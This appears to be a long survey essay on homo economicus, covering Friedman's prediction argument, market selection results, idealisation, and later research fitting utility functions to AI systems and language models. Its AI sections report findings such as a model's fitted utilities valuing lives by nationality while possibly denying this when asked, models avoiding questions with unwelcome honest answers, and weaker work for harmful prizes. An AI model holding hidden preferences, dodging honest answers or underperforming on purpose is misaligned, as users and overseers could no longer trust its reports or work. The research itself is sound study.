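People sometimes choose an act for what it indicates. In 1984, the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had students hold an arm in very cold water before and after exercise. They told some students that people with healthy hearts can bear the cold longer after exercise, and told others the opposite. Most students shifted their times in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, though this could not make their hearts healthier. Most denied that they had tried to change their times.

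## Arguments for modelling agents as ideal

Experiments like Quattrone and Tversky's show that people often don't choose as homo economicus would, and economists have acknowledged this since Mill. Those who still use the model give four main reasons: it predicts well, competition removes people who behave differently, it provides a standard for identifying mistakes, and all sciences involve simplification. An economist can accept any one of these reasons without accepting the others.

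### Billiards and falling bodies

Milton Friedman made the argument from prediction in an essay of 1953. It has three premises:

1. The purpose of a model is to predict some class of events.
2. A model serves this purpose if its predictions are accurate enough, and no rival does better at a reasonable cost.
3. Treating firms and consumers as maximisers predicts markets well enough.

If a model's predictions are true, it doesn't matter that real people don't calculate. Friedman's first example was the physics of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. A ball dropped from a 64-foot roof takes about two seconds to land, as the formula predicts, although the air around it has a pressure of 15 pounds per square inch. The formula is useless for a feather. Comparing 15 with the zero pressure of a vacuum doesn't tell us which objects the formula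 works for, so we have to test it by dropping different objects.

An expert billiards player makes his shots as if he knew the equations of motion and could solve them instantly. If we asked him how he does it, he might say that he just figures it out. Friedman thought that asking businessmen how they set prices was about as informative as asking very old people why they have lived so long.

But the "as if" argument gives us no reason to expect the model to succeed in unfamiliar cases. Suppose we move the player to a table with a slight slope. The equations still give the right shot once we include the slope, but he will probably miss until he has practised. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, make the same point about choices. If a person's choices from one collection of menus fit a consistent ranking, we can infer nothing from this about what she will choose from other menus. This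 matters because governments often ask economists about taxes and markets that don't exist yet.

Friedman answered that the circumstances in which a hypothesis works are part of the hypothesis, and that we learn them from experience. He also thought that success with one class of events should make us more confident about related ones. But how closely two classes are related depends on why the hypothesis works. Friedman noted that leaves grow on a tree as if each were seeking sunlight, but he preferred the explanation that sunlight makes leaves grow, because it belongs to a more general theory. He explained the billiards player's success by saying that anyone who couldn't get roughly the right result wouldn't be an expert. This explanation gives us confidence about the tables the player mastered, but not about sloping ones.

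Friedman admitted that the evidence for his third premise was scattered and hard to document. He relied partly on the lack of a coherent, widely accepted alternative. Economists now have several alternatives, including prospect theory and Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, so his second premise requires a comparison with them. Blume and Easley complained in 2007 that economists had seldom tested the newer theories on markets rather than on individuals in laboratories.

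### Do markets remove irrational agents?

Friedman also explained why businesses might act like maximisers without trying to. A firm that happens to behave most profitably prospers and expands, whatever its reasons, while other firms lose resources. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had used the same idea more cautiously. He dropped the assumption of maximum profit and treated the economy as a mechanism that selects among actions. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody runs hard.

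Selection supports the ideal model only if it favours maximisers, removes everyone else, and leaves a market that behaves as if everyone were a maximiser. For firms, all three are doubtful. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that a firm maximising the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount of cash, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that keep larger reserves have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Blume and Easley had also found that prices change as capital moves between firms, which can let inefficient firms drive out efficient ones. The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should model the selection.

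The argument works better for investors. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, analyse a simple market in which one of two states occurs each period. Suppose the state is the result of a fair coin toss, and traders can buy one security that pays $1 on heads and another that pays $1 on tails. Anna correctly believes that heads has a probability of 50%, while Karl believes 70%. Both have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so each does best to divide the money they invest in proportion to their probabilities. If each invests $100, the heads security costs 60 cents and the tails security 40 cents:

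| | Anna | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on heads | $50 | $70 |
| Spent on tails | $50 | $30 |
| Wealth after heads | $83.33 | $116.67 |
| Wealth after tails | $125 | $75 |

Each head multiplies the ratio of Anna's wealth to Karl's by 0.5/0.7, and each tail by 0.5/0.3. After 50 heads and 50 tails, she is about 6,100 times as rich as he is, and the heads security costs almost exactly 50 cents. Their shares of wealth change just as Bayes' rule would change the probabilities of two hypotheses about the coin.

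For markets like this, Blume and Easley give each trader a *survival index*:

s = log β − [p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)].

Here β is the weight the trader gives to utility one period from now relative to utility today, the p's are the true probabilities of the states, and the q's are the probabilities the trader assigns to them. The part in brackets is zero if the trader's probabilities are right and about 0.087 for Karl. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything. A trader with wrong beliefs can therefore outlast one with right beliefs by being patient enough. If Anna's β were 0.90 and Karl's were above about 0.982, Karl would drive her out, and the price of the heads security would settle at 70 cents.

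The index doesn't include attitudes to risk. In a *complete* market, traders can buy and sell consumption in every possible future, and they trade until

u′(Karl's consumption) / u′(Anna's consumption) = constant × (Anna's β / Karl's β)^t × (Anna's probability for the tosses so far / Karl's probability for them).

If they are equally patient, the right-hand side grows without limit, because Anna gave a much higher probability to what happened. Her marginal utility can't fall to zero, because there is only so much to consume. Karl's must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if his consumption shrinks towards zero. The argument works however cautious either of them is, provided that marginal utility becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a result of this kind for one standard model.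 Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended it to complete markets generally, as long as total resources stay within fixed limits.

These theorems support homo economicus less than they may seem to. Both Karl and Anna satisfy Savage's axioms, but Karl disappears because he is wrong about the coin. The market selects for accurate beliefs, which the axioms don't require. Blume and Easley also note that some investors who maximise expected utility lose out to traders whose rules don't fit any rational preferences, because those rules make wealth grow faster.

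A high average return is also not enough for a trader to survive. An investment that is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50% each year gains 5% on average, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $80. This counts against the suggestion, made by some economists around 1990, that overconfident traders might flourish because they take more risk and so earn more on average.

If markets are incomplete, a trader's share of total wealth may shrink towards zero even though her beliefs are correct. In an example by Blume and Easley, two people can save only by buying a single asset. One knows that it will double her money, while the other always expects it to triple his. With the preferences they assume, she saves a quarter of her wealth each period and he saves three eighths. Both earn the same actual return, so the ratio of her wealth to his falls by a third every period. If they start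 equal, she has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. She saves less because she prefers to consume more now, so she isn't making a mistake. In a complete market she could bet against his forecast and win, but here no security lets her do that.

The example is contrived, as Blume and Easley admit, but it refutes the claim that markets always punish error. *Market selection in large economies* (2019) explains that attitudes to risk affect survival again if total resources grow without limit or if there are very many traders. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) describes a market in which traders who follow rules of thumb persist because disciplined traders make trading cheaper for them. Zhang assumes these benefits instead of deriving them from prices, so the model shows only that such a market is possible.

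Selection is even weaker outside finance. Karl can lose everything because a complete market lets him pledge all his future income. But a shopper who chooses the wrong phone contract still gets paid next month, so she can keep making similar mistakes all her life.

### The ideal as a standard

In *Rationality*, Blume and Easley complain that textbooks use money pumps, which are arguments about how people should choose, to justify assuming that people do choose that way. The argument for using the ideal agent as a standard is that we need something to judge a choice against before we can call it a mistake. If we judged choices against what people usually do, common errors wouldn't count as errors. The ideal agent doesn't depend on anyone's limitations, and limited agents supposedly do better the closer they come to it.

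Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", so nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Since nobody can be certain of every theorem of arithmetic, it seems to follow that nobody is obliged to be. Similarly, a chess player who misses a win forty moves deep hasn't done anything wrong.

One can reply that evaluating a choice is different from blaming someone for it. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high is inaccurate even if nobody can build a better one. Likewise, we can say that the player's move threw away a win without criticising the player. Bounded optimality is a fairer standard for advice or blame, since agents can meet it. But bounded optimality still uses part of the ideal as a measure, because it ranks a machine's programs by their expected utility, which the machine may be unable to calculate.

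This reply doesn't explain why anyone should try to get closer to an ideal they can't reach. The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that we can approach ideals of rational belief by degrees, and that the benefits also come by degrees. Suppose Savage's cook gives a probability of 0.8 to the egg being good and 0.4 to its being rotten. He will pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is good, and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it is rotten. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he is certain to lose 20 cents. We can measure his inaccuracy by how far each probability is from the truth, which is 1 or 0, squaring these distances and adding them:

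| Probabilities (good, rotten) | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if good | Inaccuracy if rotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.40 | 20 cents | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 0.75, 0.35 | 10 cents | 0.185 | 0.985 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | none | 0.180 | 0.980 |

He doesn't need to become perfectly consistent to benefit. Going halfway to consistency halves his sure loss and makes his beliefs more accurate, whatever the egg is like.

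The cook adjusts both probabilities together. Someone who corrects only one of several faults may end up worse off, because faults can cancel out. Suppose a woman can take a gamble that is equally likely to win $100 or lose $60. She wants to make as much money as she can on average, but she is overconfident, putting her chance of winning at 60%, and she can't help counting losses double.

| Her faults | Value she gives the gamble | Choice | Actual average gain |
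|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 × 100 − 2 × 0.4 × 60 = 12 | accepts | $20 |
| Counts losses double | 0.5 × 100 − 2 × 0.5 × 60 = −10 | refuses | $0 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 | accepts | $20 |

Correcting only her overconfidence costs her $20 on average. If she had halved both faults, she would have valued the gamble at 14.5 and accepted it. Staffel's defence can therefore still hold in such cases, but only if "closer to the ideal" covers all of an agent's faults. Economists call this the problem of the *second best*. When we can't meet one condition for the best result, meeting the others may not help.

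A similar problem affects the agent's rules for learning. In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare Bayesian traders with traders who use *no-regret* methods, which adjust a portfolio towards whatever would have worked best so far and need no hypotheses about how returns arise. A trader's *regret* is the logarithm of the wealth that the best fixed portfolio would have produced, minus the logarithm of the trader's own wealth. A trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. If a Bayesian updates exactly and has a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth, its expected regret never exceeds a constant. The no-regret traders' regret grows slowly, so the Bayesian drives them out.

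But if the Bayesian leaves the true hypothesis off its list, even when it includes one very close to it, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time and the no-regret traders drive it out. The same happens if it makes tiny random errors in weighing new data against old. A small error takes a long time to ruin the Bayesian, which fits Staffel's view that small departures from the ideal do little harm. Over a long enough period, though, the cruder method does better than a slightly flawed version of the ideal one. Camara's greedy investor similarly gains by breaking an axiom.

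### Frictionless planes

Mill and Pareto both defended economic man by comparing economics to mechanics. Friedman may have defended it in a similar way. *Revisiting Friedman's F53* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2017) argues that economists have misread Friedman's 1953 essay and should take seriously its reference to *ideal types*, the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified pictures of social life. Friedman also gave the example of a chalk mark on a blackboard. We can treat the mark as a line if it represents a demand curve, but we have to treat it as a surface if we are colouring a map, and as a solid if we make chalk and want to predict how much people will use.

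The argument from simplification assumes that a few causes matter most, that leaving out the others changes the answer only a little, and that we can add them back when we need to. A block sliding down a plane with slope θ and friction μ has an acceleration of

g × (sin θ − μ × cos θ).

If the slope is 30 degrees and μ is 0.05, friction reduces the acceleration only slightly, from 16 to about 14.6 feet per second squared. But if the same block is at rest on a slope of 2 degrees, the same μ keeps it from moving at all, whereas without friction it would slide.

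Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*, distinguish approximations that merely give the wrong numbers from errors that lead to seriously misleading conclusions. Writing after the financial crisis, they put homo economicus in the latter group. That seems too sweeping, because the model makes several assumptions and they don't all behave alike. We can sort them by relaxing each one slightly:

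| Assumption | Effect of relaxing it slightly |
|---|---|
| The agent cares only about its own money | If α is 0.05 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder accepts anything above about 45 cents out of $10, instead of anything above zero |
| Information is free | At $10 per bit, the man choosing between two insurance policies picks the wrong one about one time in a thousand |
| The agent maximises expected utility | If Buchak's risk function is r(p) = p^1.01, an even chance counts as 49.7% |
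| The agent can rank any two options | If the woman's weight on income is somewhere between 0.49 and 0.51, only careers that are nearly equal go unranked |
| Calculation is free | The effect is small on short menus, but a tractable agent that obeys the axioms can guarantee almost none of the best payoff as decisions multiply |
| The agent knows every possible state | There is no general limit on the effect, since a single missing state can reverse a decision |
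| The agent's acts don't affect the states | In Newcomb's problem, a chance of influence of about 1 in 980 is enough to reverse a causal agent's choice |

An economist can usually assume selfishness, free information, expected utility and completeness, see how far the prediction misses, and then add back the complication that was left out. The prediction may still miss by a lot, because real people depart from these assumptions by more than the amounts assumed in the table. It is more dangerous to assume that calculation takes no time or effort, that the list of states is complete, or that acts don't affect the states. Before relying on a conclusion that uses one of these assumptions, an economist has to check that the conclusion would hold without it.

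There are good reasons to keep some idealisations in a model of an agent. Blume and Easley point out that a more accurate psychology might be too complicated to use in a model of a whole market, might need data that can only be collected in a laboratory, or might describe the brain without mentioning what people want. These are reasons to prefer a simple model, but they don't make conclusions that depend on the simplification more reliable.

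### Agents that aren't people

Ross argues in *The Economic Agent* that an agent in modern economics is just a "reference point" to which we attach a utility function, and doesn't have to correspond to one human body. He therefore thinks most critics of homo economicus misunderstand it when they compare it with an individual human being. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons did have a human being in mind, or at least the part of one concerned with bodily wants. But in the 1930s and 1940s Paul Samuelson started from the total demand for goods and asked only whether it was consistent with some set of preferences, not whether anyone's psychology explained those preferences.

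Ross likens people who want economists to study human beings directly to someone who tells physicists to stop modelling fields and go back to describing rocks and tables. Economists also distinguish a person's salary, which appears on her payslip, from her income, the most she could have spent during the year without ending it poorer. Income is a theoretical quantity, but nobody objects to it on those grounds.

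On this view, one body may contain more than one agent. The economist Thomas Schelling described a contest within a smoker between a part that wants nicotine and a part that wants to give it up. Each part may have consistent preferences even if the smoker's behaviour is inconsistent. But economists who divide a person this way can no longer tell what is good for her from her preferences alone, because they first have to decide which part's preferences count.

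Ross's view also seems to make the model harder to refute. If a person's choices are inconsistent, an economist can always look for a smaller or larger agent whose choices are consistent, much as a defender of independence can redescribe the outcomes. But a group's choices can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. Suppose three partners run a firm by majority vote. One ranks three projects A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. The firm then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one, so it has no utility function even though every partner has one.

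## AI systems as approximations to homo economicus

Some researchers think homo economicus is a better model of machines than of people. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, the computer scientists Parkes and Wellman (2015) described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic homo economicus, which they named *machina economicus*. They also asked what rules would suit an economy of such machines.

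### Markets for machines

Economists who design markets work out what rational participants would do under each set of rules, then choose the rules that lead to a good result. Parkes and Wellman suggested that this theory may be more relevant to machines than to people, because machines can come closer to meeting its assumptions. Machines might therefore trade under rules very different from ours.

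In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes described how a market designer can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose every participant in a market has a best strategy, given her preferences. The designer could instead ask everyone for their preferences and play those strategies for them. Nobody would gain by lying, because a lie would only make the designer play a worse strategy for the liar. A designer can therefore consider only markets in which honesty is everyone's best strategy, which economists call the *revelation principle*. Parkes regards internet advertising as a working version, since advertisers state their goals and budgets and software acts for them.

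Bidders do best to bid honestly in an auction where the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays the second-highest bid. If a click is worth $3 to an advertiser, she should bid $3. Bidding $2 would change the result only if the best rival bid were between $2 and $3, and she would then lose a click that she could have had for less than $3. Bidding $4 would change it only if the best rival bid were between $3 and $4, and she would then pay more than the click is worth to her. The economists John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that people in laboratory auctions of this kind tended to bid more than the item was worth to them, whereas a program can be written to bid exactly that amount.

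But Parkes thought that perfect rationality would remain out of reach for machines in many complex settings, so machina economicus might need economic theories of its own. Researchers had effectively solved one two-player version of poker by 2015, but only after decades of work.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, the economist Naudé (2023) agrees that machines may resemble homo economicus more than people do, but notes that their computing power is finite. He argues that expected utility theory confines AI to narrow applications, which he compares to Savage's small worlds. A poker program is one such application. On his argument, the theory should be the worst fit for the most general systems, such as those that answer questions on any subject.

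### Programs that maximise by design

The machines most like the textbook agent are programs that learn by *reinforcement learning*. They try out actions, receive numerical rewards, and adjust their behaviour to get more. If V(s) is the highest expected total reward that a program can get starting from situation s, then it satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = maximum over a of [r(s, a) + β × (P(s₁ | s, a) × V(s₁) + … + P(sₙ | s, a) × V(sₙ))].

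Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, β is the weight on rewards one step later, and s₁ to sₙ are the situations that might come next. If we know all the probabilities and there aren't too many situations, we can solve the equation directly. Reinforcement learning estimates V from experience instead, so it can handle problems too large to write down.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recommends reinforcement learning to economists but warns that its methods are brittle, need a lot of data, and can be sensitive to small choices in their setup. There is no general guarantee that the program will find the best policy, except in problems small enough for it to keep a separate entry for every situation. It can settle on a worse policy without any sign that something is wrong. It also needs an accurate simulator to practise in. In Rawat's simulations,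 exact methods generally did as well as reinforcement learning or better on the problems they could solve. So even if a designer writes down the utility function, we can't assume that the finished program maximises it.

### Must a capable machine avoid exploitation?

Others have argued that advanced AI will maximise expected utility whether or not anyone designs it to, because otherwise people could exploit it. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed early versions of this argument, and the philosopher Adam Bales reconstructed it in 2023 with three premises:

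1. *Exploitability*: an agent that violates any of the four axioms of expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. *Avoidance*: AI as capable as humans won't accept such trades, because developers, competition and AI itself will all push it towards competence.
3. *Informativeness*: if we know that an AI system acts as if it maximises expected utility, we can make useful predictions about it.

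The first two premises, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, imply that such AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. The third premise makes this conclusion useful, but Bales rejects all three.

Exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Bales thinks we could repair the argument by dropping continuity and using a weaker theory, or by assuming continuity for simplicity. If Thornley is right that agents can leave options unranked without losing money, the argument needs a similar repair for completeness.

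Avoidance is harder to defend. Company boards often vote by majority, so they can have cyclic preferences, like the firm with three partners, yet many of these companies survive fierce competition. Such a flaw is harmless unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect a machine from someone who lies to it, threatens it or has better information. The effort of making its preferences consistent could instead go into improving its judgment, and complete consistency may take too much computation.

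Bales adds that a machine with cyclic preferences may not want to remove them from its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it built a successor that preferred A to C, the successor would pay to replace C with A. The original machine would consider both the payment and the replacement losses, because it prefers C to A.

Bales may underestimate how easily other people could find such flaws. The dean in Gustafsson's example had to know one professor's preferences, but anyone with access to an AI system can question it thousands of times and then use what they learn against every other copy. This gives developers a stronger reason to fix flaws that someone could profit from, though not much reason to fix the rest.

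Bales rejects informativeness because, as with the Allais choices, we can redescribe the outcomes so that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even if an agent pays to trade in a circle, we can say that it values different things at different moments. We need to know something about what an agent wants before we can predict its behaviour.

Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation will probably push AI closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise be, especially in situations that it meets often or where others are likely to take advantage of it. He suggests that we might learn something about the utility functions of later systems by studying current ones.

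### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

Several researchers have looked for utility functions in *language models*, the systems behind chatbots. They might find three different things. A model may answer a set of questions consistently. It may have a stable utility function, which still predicts its answers when the questions or their wording change. And it may act to bring about the outcomes to which that function assigns high utility.

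In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Because answers can vary, the researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

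They then assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies at random around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match the recorded choices.

Suppose three outcomes have averages of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 69% of the time, and the first over the third 93% of the time. With the variances fixed, the first two percentages determine the third, so the model's answers could easily have failed to fit.

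Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the expected utility of its prizes. Some of the fitted utilities were alarming. GPT-4o's implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

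These questions can't test completeness. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of it, but the woman who was undecided between law and the clarinet would also answer "A" or "B" if she had to choose. If a model always answered "A", averaging over both orders of the options would give 50%, which looks the same as indifference.

### Whether the utilities extend to new questions

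Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of answers. They used some of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes to build 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable. A ladder might run, for example, from a badly polluted river to one clean enough to drink from. They had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model sometimes chooses the river over a new library, it should choose the river at least as often when the river is cleaner.

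When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared the versions with other statements, only 59.5% of the sequences never fell as the version improved. A model might therefore prefer the cleaner river to the dirtier river, the dirtier river to the library, and the library to the cleaner river, a cycle that a money pump could exploit.

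The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. Curves that never fall still matched the data closely, so many of the dips must have been small. A version's place on its ladder also helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had left out of the fitting. A utility function therefore describes these models roughly but is unreliable for options that are close together.

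The test is too lenient in one respect, because a model that chose the library every time, however clean the river was, would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% when it could reason before answering, but its choices changed little from one end of the ladders to the other.

Ajayi and colleagues also dispute the claim that larger models are more coherent. These are the shares of sequences that never fell for three sizes of GPT-5.4:

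| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but it also reduced the share of sequences with a clear upward trend, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. The middle-sized model did best in both columns. This can be consistent with the earlier finding about cycles, because three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart in value. A large model may rank them correctly and still make mistakes about neighbouring rungs of a ladder.

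### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied how twelve models choose between investments. In one of their examples, investment A has an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and investment B has an average return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. They represent the value of an investment with average return μ and standard deviation σ as

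V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where β now measures aversion to risk. With returns written as decimals, A is worth 0.05 − 0.0125β and B is worth 0.12 − 0.0544β, so a model should choose A if its β is above about 1.67.

A language model scores every possible next piece of text, then draws one at random, with higher-scoring pieces more likely to be drawn. For models whose inner workings are public, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores for "A" and "B" directly and treat the gap between them as a difference in utility. For other models, they had to estimate β from repeated choices, as economists do with people.

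All twelve models were risk averse, but to different degrees, so an investor's portfolio could depend on which company's model she asked. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, and they almost always preferred an investment with a higher return and a lower risk. They did worse on two other tests, which made changes that would not affect homo economicus. Moving an investment to a different place in the menu could change its score, and adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the first two could change how strongly a model preferred one of them over the other. The ranking stayed fairly stable, so these errors mattered mostly when a model was close to indifferent.

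Buchanan and Foster also trained one model further to produce whatever β they chose, and its choices closely matched the target. A model's owner may therefore be able to adjust its attitude to risk through training.

The models discussed so far all answered without reasoning first. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether several families of models satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that they did so more often when they reasoned before answering. They then studied a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. Given a choice between a certain sum and a gamble, it almost always took whichever paid more on average. By that rule, it would take a 10% chance of $100 over a certain $5. It showed little loss aversion and hardly distorted the probabilities.

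But Qwen3-4B had a strong preference for a known 50% chance over an unknown one with the same average payoff. This would violate Savage's axioms if the model also preferred the known chance when betting on the opposite result. Its attitude to risk was also easy to change. When Tak and colleagues prompted it to feel afraid, it almost stopped gambling. It may only have been playing a frightened character, but a utility function measured before that prompt would have predicted its choices badly.

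### Whether models act on their preferences

Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report, from *revealed* preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state in general terms with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the scenarios were hypothetical too, since a model told that it controls a runaway trolley does not actually control one.

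Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities carry over to another kind of question, but the models only had to name an option, not act on their choice.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and saving the lives of animals or of people of various religions and nationalities. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

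Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The instructions presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome each was written for. Across 8,400 comparisons, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of those that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance.

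Zhou and Ackerman then changed other parts of the instructions to check that the models could do better and that the judges would notice:

| First version of the instructions | Second version | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks highly | Prize it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
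| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

Urging the models to do their best clearly improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a preferred prize did so in none. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help either.

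A model might also ignore the prize because it doesn't believe the sponsor is real. Homo economicus wouldn't work harder for a prize it thought was imaginary, however much it wanted the prize. The harmful prizes made the work worse, which counts against this explanation. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the worse work could be a learned reaction to harmful requests that doesn't involve weighing outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

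Wang and colleagues found preferences that do affect models' behavior. They had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models, which also had fewer cycles in their preferences. The models strongly avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

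These choices have consequences because the model has to do the task it chooses. But it gives up only the other task, so the experiment doesn't measure how much effort the model would make to get the task it prefers. For example, a model could consistently choose metaphors over alphabetical lists and still not write a better essay when the reward is being given the metaphor task.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict how the same models will play the last round of a game, when they no longer have to plan ahead. The predictions cover the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the effect on the environment. The gap between predicted and actual results was most consistent for the model's own monetary payoff.
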